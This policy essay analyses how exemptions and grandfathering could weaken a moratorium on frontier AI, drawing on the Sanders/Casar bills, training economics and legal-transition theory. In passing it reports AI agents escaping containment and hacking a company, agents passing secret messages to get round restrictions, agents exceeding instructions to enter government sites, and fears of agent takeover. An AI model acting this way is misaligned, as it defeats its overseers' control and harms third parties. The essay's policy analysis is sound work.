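# How exemptions and grandfathered projects could hollow out a pause on frontier AI development

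## What an AI pause would stop and what an exemption would let continue

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary halt to the development of the most capable AI models, those at or near the highest general ability reached so far. A company can pause voluntarily, or a law or treaty can impose a pause, which is then called a moratorium. Supporters fear that developers will build systems that nobody can control or that help someone make a biological weapon, while opponents expect a pause to mean losing medical advances, money and a lead over rival countries.

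When a pause on frontier AI development took effect, companies would already be selling some models, training others and constructing new buildings, and they would ask lawmakers to let them continue. An exemption is a provision that lets someone do what the pause forbids others to do. With enough exemptions, or a single broad one, most of the work the pause was meant to stop could continue while it was in force.

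### How developers make a frontier model

The work begins with building data centres, which are filled with specialised chips and take a year or more to complete. There the developer runs pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model starts as billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

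Engineers measure the size of this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single piece of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text.

The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that takes a little over ten days. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same chips would take more than nine months. Developers save copies of the parameters during training, so a run that stops can restart from the last copy. The company loses time and pays for idle chips but keeps the partly trained model.

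Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet much use to anyone. Post-training, the later training that refines or extends the model, turns it into a product. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its attempts, and reward it for solving mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They can repeat this on the same pretrained model many times and sell each result as a new version. In the broad sense, a training run is any computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, which includes post-training.

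Before a company releases a model, its staff test the model and use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. The company then releases the model by selling access to it or by publishing its parameters for anyone to download, and publication is very hard to undo. After release, the company runs the model for customers, which uses a great many chips but doesn't change the parameters.

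### Where a pause could bite

On the first day of a moratorium, a company might sell model A and be post-training model B, which its engineers already use. It might also be three weeks into pretraining model C and still building the data centre where it plans to train model D.

For at least the first year or two, a rule restricting chips and data centers would stop only model D. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) is a rule of this kind. A rule restricting training runs would stop C, and it would also stop further training of B if it covered post-training. Under either rule, model A would stay on sale and the engineers could keep using B as it stands.

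Research is harder for a pause to stop, because much of it consists of small experiments on better training methods, which look like any other computing from the outside. Better methods let a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations. A company that spent a two-year pause only on this research could then train a far stronger model on the chips it already had.

A rule about release keeps B and C from the public but lets the company finish both and use them in-house. That would satisfy people worried about misuse by customers, but it does little for those worried about losing control of a model inside the laboratory. In a recent case of such a loss of control, over a thousand OpenAI agents, meaning copies of a model that act on their own, escaped containment and hacked the firm Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. OpenAI took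 nearly two weeks to notice the July 2026 breach, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The agents were working on an assignment from OpenAI, with no customer involved.

If the moratorium stops project C but exempts project B, the company can also move C's chips to B and train B more than anyone had planned. An exempt project may therefore grow after it wins the exemption, using resources the moratorium freed elsewhere in the company.

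### The kinds of exemption

Grandfathering exempts a project because it already existed by a cut-off date set in the law. For the company above, that could exempt A, B and C, and also D if pouring concrete is enough to count as existing. Grandfathering also needs a modification rule, which sets how much an exempt project may change before it loses its exemption. Without one, the company could keep post-training model A and calling it the same model, and after enough rounds its customers would be using a much more capable model than the one lawmakers had agreed to exempt.

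A case-by-case exemption, or waiver, lets a project continue only if an official or body approves its application. The outcome depends on who decides, what test they apply, and how much they know beyond what the applicant told them.

Category exemptions allow work done for a particular purpose, and the usual candidates are military work, medicine and safety research. But frontier models are general, so a model that a company trains to help design drugs can also write software, whatever purpose the company put on its application. Military projects are also secret, so outside inspectors may never see them. Safety research has the most sympathetic claim, because researchers need powerful models to study how to control them. But the OpenAI agents that got loose in July were taking part in a safety exercise, and an exemption for safety research might well have covered it. Safety research can also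 improve commercial products. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop training on human ratings to make models do what people want, and the same technique made chatbots worth paying for.

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Everything below it can continue, though lawmakers present the threshold as a matter of scope and few would call it an exemption. How much continues depends on where the threshold is set and what counts toward it. Bills in Congress use both 10^25 and 10^26, and the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run worked out earlier exceeds the first but not the second. Suppose model B used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in pretraining before the moratorium and needs another 5 × 10^24 for post-training. Under a 10^25 threshold, the post-training is legal if the law counts each run separately, but illegal if it counts all the compute ever used to train the model.

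The law can set a date on which any of these exemptions ends unless someone renews it, though few people ask for such a date on their own exemption.

### Proposals up to December 2026

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* reproduces the passage. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

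The letter's signatories called for a halt to training and made no exception for runs already under way, so a large run in progress would have had to stop. GPT-4 itself could have stayed on sale. The signatories also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor, but no such pause followed.

In 2025 the same institute gathered over 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, which roughly means AI that far surpasses people. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the conditions for lifting the prohibition are broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support. In July 2026 AI company staff issued their own statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

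Some companies had by then made conditional promises to pause. According to Sanders' office, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a system exceeded their ability to operate it safely, while Anthropic undertook in 2023 to pause scaling, delay new models, or both. Sanders thinks none of the three has done anything meaningful to honour these promises. Each promise also left the company to judge when the condition had been met, which is a large part of the case for a law.

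### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the text on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a temporary moratorium on advanced AI.

The moratorium would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by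 Casar, Sanders*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

That ending condition sets no date, and staffing a new cabinet department can take years. A Congress or president that disliked the moratorium could prolong it by acting slowly, or end it early by hiring fast and writing minimal rules. A company that cannot tell whether the moratorium will last eight months or five years has a strong reason to seek an exemption at the outset.

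Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not say what would happen to existing models and training runs. It contains no cut-off date, grandfathering clause or provision for runs in progress. The plainest reading is that the moratorium covers development and that continuing a run is development, so work on model C would stop on the first day. Sanders' call in September to "immediately pause" work on more powerful AI supports this reading. But a company's lawyers would argue that a run that has used 6 × 10^24 operations on its way to 10^26 is not yet a system trained on 10^25, unless the law also counted planned operations.

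The Act's effect on models already on sale is less clear. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the Act. A halt to development would seem to let OpenAI keep selling it, perhaps until the charters took effect. The summary leaves open whether Astra would then need the approval that new models need before deployment, and whether OpenAI could post-train it before the charters took effect.

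The permanent ban might cover Astra anyway. In their summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Press accounts of the bill unveiled three weeks later describe a system that exceeds people, which is a stricter test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning. If the law says "match", a prosecutor could cite his remark as evidence that the ban covers Astra.

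The Act would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, on the sponsors' own account, models in use today have these traits. The objection is a good one, because Sanders' office had itself described OpenAI agents that sent one another secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. The sponsors have a partial answer. Their summary would put the new agency in charge of removing dangerous capabilities as well as destroying superintelligence, so a company might be allowed to repair a model instead of withdrawing it. But repair generally means more post-training, which a moratorium on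 development would seem to forbid, so the law would need an exemption for it.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he praised medical breakthroughs, but he did not promise medicine an exemption. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety division, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes similar bills in Britain as well as the United States, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty.

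### Three positions on existing projects

Whoever drafts such a law will have to decide what happens to models A, B, C and D, and there are three main positions on this.

- **Halt existing projects.** Projects already under way should stop along with everything else, because they include the most advanced work there is.
- **Let them finish.** Developers should be free to complete what they lawfully began, and the moratorium should bind only new projects.
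- **Allow narrow exemptions that expire.** Existing projects should stop unless they fit a tightly drawn exemption, and each exemption should end on a fixed date unless its holder can justify a renewal.

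## The case for halting projects already under way

The case for a complete halt is that the most advanced projects under way when a moratorium began would also be the most dangerous, and a grandfathering clause would let them continue. A company with an exemption would gain on every rival that had to stop. It would then spend money to keep the exemption, and its rivals would ask for exemptions too. The moratorium would soon bind mainly the companies that had nothing important under way.

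### The projects furthest along

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in preparation, might meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Earlier that month, OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra because the model might find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on them by itself, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Astra was expensive, far along and weeks from release, and grandfathering clauses protect such projects. If a moratorium with such a clause had begun then, it would have stopped younger and probably weaker projects and let Astra continue.

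In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. About a week later it held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. So a developer can stop its largest runs at short notice, and a legal halt would not require anything impossible. An open-ended halt would be a much heavier burden, because OpenAI chose when to pause and could resume when its own staff were satisfied.

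The strength of the case for halting projects already under way depends on how soon the danger arrives. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He worried that a swarm of badly behaved agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over in a similar period and wants a pause. If they are roughly right, a six-month exemption would cover half or more of the time left. By contrast, someone who expects the danger in 2045 would lose very little by letting the present runs finish.

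Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who know the edge is close but not where it is. He thinks they should stop the car rather than slow down. The comparison also fits exemptions, because an official who lets a training run finish is guessing that it will end before the edge.

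### How an exemption creates its own defenders

Suppose lawmakers stop three companies' training runs but let a fourth company finish. The three keep selling their existing models, while the fourth releases the only new one, takes their customers and uses the new model in its own research.

Small leads matter a lot in this industry. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company that trained for four months while its rivals were paused could therefore gain more than the entire gap between the leaders.

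The company would spend heavily to keep such a valuable exemption, and few people would spend much to end it, because the profits go to one set of owners and employees while the added risk is spread thinly over everyone else. The exemption also becomes harder to end over time. Before the law passes, the company is asking for a favour. A year later, it has hired staff and borrowed money because of the exemption, and ending it means taking a working product away from paying customers. Owners of old American power plants, which were exempt from pollution rules for new ones, were in much the same position for decades.

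The exempt company would also have a reason to defend the moratorium, which would hold back its competitors. Some supporters of a pause might welcome such a rich ally, but the company would be defending a pause that left the leading project alone, and it would fight any attempt to tighten the rules.

Officials who grant exemptions would also feel the pressure. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want to slow AI down, warns that companies will press risk assessors to find their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this. The group sees an advantage in computing limits that apply equally to every frontier company, because a government can't easily use them to punish a company it dislikes, and a bribe to ignore forbidden computing is easier to catch than a slanted judgement about risk. The group also proposes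 restricting which AI models companies may use for AI research. Ideally it would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

The three companies that had to stop could fight their rival's exemption or ask for their own. Fighting it would at best leave all four idle, while a new exemption would let the applicant resume work, so most would probably ask. Their public statements suggest the same. The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people signed, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival laboratories, with staff in September. Demis Hassabis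 of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused. If any one laboratory were exempt, that condition would not hold for the rest.

Foreign laboratories are a harder problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Refusing exemptions at home would not prevent that. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which leaves room for a pause of months but not of many years. Lifland (2026), one of the group's forecasters, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Chinese officials would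 find that hard to believe if the United States exempted its leading training run.

### A bill with no grandfathering

Sanders introduced his data centre bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and a House companion, H.R. 9442, followed in June. Under the Senate text, the "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment.

The word "commence" stops a company from breaking ground on a new site. Without "proceed", companies could finish every half-built data centre in the country, and they would argue in court about whether a fence and a hole in the ground counted as a start. Adding "proceed" means a builder has to stop work already under way, whether the foundations have just been poured or the power is a week from being switched on. The rule needs no cut-off date, because starting early does not exempt a project.

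The words "upgrading" and "existing" cover growth at sites that already operate. The bill defines an AI data centre to include its equipment and "stationary items, such as server racks", so a company that has filled half of an open hall with racks would seem unable to fill the other half. The definition also treats connected sites under common control as a single data centre, which makes it harder to claim that an extension is somebody else's new building.

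The bill still leaves a gap because it doesn't define "upgrading", and chips fail and need replacing. Swapping a failed chip for an identical one is plainly a repair, but the company may no longer be able to buy the old type, and the new type may be three times as fast. Even a law with no exemptions therefore needs some version of a modification rule.

The sponsors' own summary shows how easily a law's wording could allow a grandfathering claim. *Section by Section* describes a moratorium on the construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects". If the law used that wording, the owner of a half-built centre would say that the project wasn't new.

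S. 4214 has no exemption for military, medical or safety work, and no official can grant a waiver. The Secretary of Energy can inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison term, so a company that expected to need no further permits might risk violating it. The moratorium lasts until Congress has passed laws that provide for government review of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers and protect communities near data centres, and one of those laws must expressly end the moratorium. Companies couldn't easily move their construction abroad either, because the bill would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training, to any country without comparable laws.

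Almost everything inside the centres already built would still continue, because S. 4214 does not limit what owners do with the chips they have. A company could sell its current models, finish the training run it had started and then begin a larger one. It could also take chips away from customers to use in the larger run. Research on better training methods would continue too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) doubts that limits on computing alone would do much to stop this research. He catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing each had taken to develop.

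S. 4214 does not grandfather buildings, but the projects furthest along are training runs. Anyone persuaded by the argument about Astra would want the same wording applied to training, so that the training of a model above a stated size may not commence or proceed. Including "proceed" would do less damage to training than to construction, because a training run can restart from its last saved copy, while a half-built data centre is exposed to the weather as the builder's loans fall due.

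### How much delay an exemption costs

A small calculation shows what is at stake. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let a pause last P months. Exempt runs deliver r months of ordinary progress during it. For the rest of the pause, the work that the law permits continues at a share s of ordinary speed, where 0 means a standstill and 1 means that the pause has no effect. Progress during the pause is then r + s(P − r) months. Without a pause it would have been P months, and the difference is

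delay gained = (1 − s)(P − r).

If a twelve-month pause allows four months of exempt progress and other work continues at half speed, the delay is 0.5 × 8 = 4 months. With no exempt runs, it is 0.5 × 12 = 6 months. The table gives the delay in months for other values, again assuming a twelve-month pause.

| Speed of permitted work (s) | No exempt progress | 4 months exempt | 8 months exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
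| 0.25 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Four exempt months remove a third of the delay from a 12-month pause in every row, because the fraction lost is always the number of exempt months divided by the length of the pause (r/P). Lawmakers could recover that time only by making the pause four months longer for everybody. Amodei has said that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If permitted work continues at half speed, gaining one extra year would require a 24-month pause without exemptions, or a 28-month pause with four exempt months.

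The value of s matters even more, and it may be close to 1 if the law stops only the largest training runs. Lifland's group modelled Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, during which research continued, and found that it put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Two or three days out of 42 gives an s of about 0.94. A year-long pause with the same s would gain about three weeks, and the four-month exemption would remove only one of them. That estimate covers a short delay at one company, and researchers would run short of useful things to do in a longer halt. Still, refusing exemptions achieves little unless the pause also covers research and the models that companies use in-house. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a pause, which would require companies to spend all their computing on serving outside customers.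 Even then, it expects engineers to keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

The formula leaves out what companies would do before and after the pause. They would see it coming and bring work forward, and one extra month of progress beforehand would cut a six-month delay to five. Afterwards, they could catch up. Researchers would have better training methods waiting, which *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls an "algorithmic overhang", and the companies might have a stock of unused chips. If they recovered half the lost progress in the following year, a six-month delay would shrink to three months, and a four-month delay to two.

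This calculation counts every month of progress equally, although some months matter more than others. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when systems are most capable and mistakes are most dangerous. Exempt runs would add their months of progress at that late stage.

### The reply that one more model does little harm

A company with a nearly finished model will point out that the world already has models almost as good. This argument has some merit, because finishing a new model can't change much if the old one is nearly as useful. Astra went on sale less than a month after OpenAI paused some of the work on it, and no catastrophe followed. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to test a rule that companies wait 60 days before using each new model for research. In their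 forecast, the rule delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind.

But every developer can say the same about its own run, and AI progress consists largely of models that are each somewhat better than the last. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many models would be part-trained at any cut-off date before then, and a clause written for one sympathetic project would cover them all.

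A finished model also speeds up the research that the pause still permits, which raises s in the formula. If the exempt model, once finished, raises permitted research from 50 to 60 per cent of ordinary speed, the delay falls from 4 months to 3.2. Lawmakers could remove much of this harm by letting the company finish the model but forbidding it to use the model for research. Inspectors would then have to check how the company was using the model internally and decide whether that counted as research. The model could also be stolen, since the AI Futures Project considers American AI companies far from secure against foreign governments.

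Finally, nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone can test it. A developer can honestly tell a regulator that its unfinished training run will produce a model only slightly better than the last one, and still be wrong. OpenAI could have said that about Astra before the tests came back.

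## The case for letting existing projects finish

Developers who want to finish their projects have better arguments than that one more model does little harm. They began the work lawfully, and stopping it halfway could waste a great deal of money. A moratorium that exempted them would have fewer powerful opponents, and a country that stops its own leading projects might lose its lead to a rival. Economists and lawyers have debated most of these arguments for decades in relation to taxes, pollution and land. Two Harvard professors, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, disagree about when the law should protect what people did under the old rules, and the details of their disagreement matter a lot for how a moratorium should treat an unfinished training run.

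### What developers could fairly expect

People plan around existing law. A company that starts a legal training run in October signs contracts for chips and power, hires staff and promises customers a product, and a ban in December upsets those plans. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 1994 that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted", a passage that Shavell (2008) quotes in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*.

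Customers also make plans that depend on access to models. In 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The company objected that the method of getting around its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models could do much the same, and that nobody had shown any harm.

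Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, considers appeals to expectation circular. Developers will expect protection for existing projects only if governments usually grant it, so their expectations can't settle what lawmakers ought to do. AI developers have also had plenty of warning, since the open letter calling for a pause came out in March 2023 and several companies had themselves promised to stop under certain conditions. But most bills in Congress fail, and a company that halted work for each of them would finish very little. The fairness claim is weak for a training run that began the week before the vote, but reasonably strong for one that began before any bill had a serious chance of passing.

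Climate policy has a similar dispute over whether countries that already pollute heavily should receive larger emission rights. *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* defends the practice, but it calls "first-come first-served" a dubious basis and finds respect for investments a more sensible one. An AI developer's best claim is likewise to recover the money it spent in good faith, and a payment might satisfy that claim without letting the training run continue.

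In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, Shavell (2014) argues that lawmakers should generally choose a somewhat weaker rule than they otherwise would, because companies can rarely insure against a change in the law. Insurers seldom cover this risk because a single law can hit all of their customers at once. In 2008 he had rejected insurance as a reason for grandfathering, partly because private insurance markets existed. His newer argument would support a weaker rule for everyone, such as a shorter pause, as well as it would support an exemption. Kaplow adds that large companies with many shareholders already spread their risks, so the argument is stronger for an employee or a small supplier than for a leading laboratory.

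### When altering old work costs more than it saves

Shavell's own case for grandfathering is about cost. Suppose a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the law then required, and a better and cheaper one is now on sale. A new factory should buy the new scrubber. The old factory would pay the same full price, but would gain only the improvement over the scrubber it already has.

He gives the example of a safety device that leaves a 7 per cent risk of an accident costing $700,000, an expected loss of $49,000. A new device would cost $20,000 and cut the risk to 5 per cent. The expected loss would fall to $35,000, but the price of the device would bring the total to $55,000, so society does better to leave the old device in place. If the accident would instead cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4 per cent, keeping the old device would cost $63,000 and replacing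 it $58,000, so the owner should have to replace it.

With the other costs that Shavell considers, grandfathering makes sense when

price of new device + cost of switching − resale value of old device − upkeep of old device > reduction in expected harm.

If the old device in the $700,000 example cost $9,000 to maintain, switching would become worthwhile, because it would cost a net $11,000 and prevent $14,000 of expected harm.

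American zoning rules roughly follow this logic. If a new rule requires houses to stand 50 feet from the road, towns let an older house stay at 30 feet, since moving it would cost tens of thousands of dollars for a mostly aesthetic gain. Towns often refuse such exemptions from rules on safety fences and dangerous signs, because owners can comply cheaply and doing so protects people from injury.

The European Union has treated finished AI models in much the same way. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn material if that isn't feasible, but they must disclose and justify any missing information, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). However, these companies must give regulators documents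 and risk assessments, and they have not been told to stop developing models.

Some early advocates of strict AI rules were willing to make a similar concession. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, was drafting a plan for the government to license frontier models. One of its staff, writing in a personal capacity, said the group would exempt open models that developers had already published, because recalling them was intractable. That reason applies only to models whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it had not released the model's parameters.

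Unfinished training runs fit Shavell's theory less well. His factory deserves leniency because its old scrubber already removes some of the smoke. If it had no scrubber, a new one would bring the full benefit, and the only reason left for an exemption would be the extra cost of fitting equipment to a building not designed for it. Developers have their own safeguards, but they began their current runs without having to meet any legal standard for when a frontier run is safe enough to continue. Their case for an exemption therefore depends mostly on the cost of stopping.

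Whether to let a training run finish also depends on how much harm it might do. Suppose stopping a run costs its owner and customers $2 billion, and the model could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Stopping is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 5,000. Nobody can measure a chance that small, and people who disagree about it will disagree about the exemption even if they accept the rest of Shavell's argument. He sees no need for grandfathering where companies must pay for all the harm they cause, because they will then compare the costs themselves, but no AI developer could pay $10 trillion.

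### How an expected exemption changes what developers do

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, treats a change in the law as another business risk. His later paper compares it to the risk of flooding. People build too much on flood plains when the government promises to pay for flood damage. Similarly, companies will invest too much in products that might be harmful if the government promises to protect them when the products turn out to be so.

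In a hypothetical AI case, a training run costs $1 billion and will earn $1.3 billion if the developer can finish the model and sell it. The developer sees a 30 per cent chance that a ban will come first and make the run worthless. Without an exemption, the expected revenue is 0.7 × $1.3 billion, or $910 million, and the developer doesn't start. With a guaranteed exemption, it expects the full $1.3 billion and goes ahead, so the promise of an exemption leads to the kind of run that the ban was meant to prevent.

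Kaplow's argument depends on the new rule being a good one. If lawmakers are likely to ban something harmless, deterring companies from it in advance is a loss, so the argument will not persuade anyone who thinks a pause is a mistake.

Shavell replies differently, arguing that a regulated factory has to install whichever scrubber the law prescribes, so the hope of a later exemption can't tempt it to install a worse one. He also thinks that a competent regulator would grant exemptions only where a change would be wasteful. This reply works for scrubbers, but frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves when to start a training run and how large to make it. A promised exemption could influence both decisions, so Kaplow's argument fits AI better on this point. Shavell also concedes that grandfathering can draw companies into a harmful activity early, so that they qualify.

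Environmental cases support the same conclusion. Damon, Cole, Ostrom and colleagues (2019), in *Grandfathering*, reviewed cases from old systems of shared resources to climate negotiations and found that grandfathering removes users' incentive to clean up before regulation arrives. It may even put a developer that holds back voluntarily at a disadvantage. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until January 2027 to improve security and alignment. A moratorium that exempted all runs in progress in December 2026 would have let a rival finish a run it had already started, while Anthropic would have had no new pretraining run to exempt.

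In *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (2022), Costello and Grainger propose a remedy they call "reverse-grandfathering". The government still gives existing firms free rights, but firms no longer get more of them by polluting or fishing more beforehand. In their model of nearly 5,000 fishing firms on the high seas, this left substantially larger fish stocks than ordinary grandfathering or an auction. A comparable AI law could give the first permits after a pause to the companies that had held back.

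### A half-built plant and a half-finished training run

Stopping a training run halfway wastes less than stopping construction of a power plant halfway. The unfinished plant generates no electricity, slowly deteriorates and has little other use. The AI developer still has the last saved copy of its model, which costs little to store and does not decay, and can use its chips for other work the same day.

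A $1 billion training run might be half finished when the moratorium begins. The developer can't recover the $500 million already spent whether it stops or continues, so that sunk cost is not in itself a reason to continue. After the pause, the developer can load the saved copy and finish the model for the other $500 million. If researchers have meanwhile found methods that halve the computing required, it can instead train an equally good model from scratch for $500 million and delete the copy. Either way, the pause does not increase the remaining bill. The developer does lose what the model would have earned during the pause, and whatever it spends on chips and staff that it can't put to other use.

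In Shavell's formula, chips that can do other work count as a high resale value, which weakens the case for an exemption. The most obvious other work is serving customers with existing models. It is uncertain how much of its spending a developer could recover this way, but *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model, and made a gross profit of about $2 billion after paying for the computing. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release.

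GPT-5 earned too little partly because it led so briefly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the underlying model within three months. If a moratorium had stopped every competitor too, GPT-5 might have stayed ahead longer, and at the same rate of gross profit it would have covered the $5 billion in ten months. Dubach notes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that limits on training could let AI companies collect profits in this way.

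Ten months may be optimistic, because gross profit leaves out salaries and marketing. After subtracting those, Sevilla and colleagues find that OpenAI roughly broke even on running its models, which left nothing to repay research. A forum post, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, cites a more hopeful estimate, a gross margin of more than 70 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. With a 70 per cent margin on the same $6 billion, OpenAI would have needed a little under five months. The developer with the best case for finishing its run is probably a small one that has borrowed heavily and has no earlier model to sell.

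All of this assumes the pause ends. Under a moratorium without an end date, such as the one Sanders and Casar proposed, the developer doesn't know when it can use the saved copy, and the engineers who understand the run may leave. Under a permanent ban, the copy is worthless. Foreign competitors could also make the saved copy obsolete. Still, for a pause of a year or so, a half-built plant is a poor comparison for a training run but a much better one for a half-built data centre. The efficiency argument is therefore stronger for project D in the earlier example, the building, than for project C, the run.

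### Buying off the best-organised opponents

A company that stands to lose billions of dollars from a moratorium will oppose it more strongly than most citizens will support it. Kaplow gives the example of taxi owners who paid high prices for their licences and resist any plan to open the trade to competition, but who might accept the plan if somebody compensated them. Damon and colleagues criticise grandfathering, but found that it can be the only way to get the parties to negotiate.

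Supporters of a pause should take this seriously, because a strict bill achieves no delay if it fails to pass. In the earlier illustration, a twelve-month pause produced six months of delay without exempt runs and four with them. If the strict bill has a 20 per cent chance of passing, its expected delay is 1.2 months. An exemption that raised the chance to 40 per cent would increase the expected delay to 1.6 months, but one that raised the chance only to 25 per cent would reduce the delay to one month. On these figures, lawmakers should accept the exemption only if it makes the bill at least one and a half times as likely to pass.

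Kaplow doubts that such bargains generally serve the public. Lawmakers can use them to win over the opponents of a bad law as easily as those of a good one, and lawmakers tend to compensate the losers with the most influence. Companies that expect protection later also have more reason to lobby for favours now.

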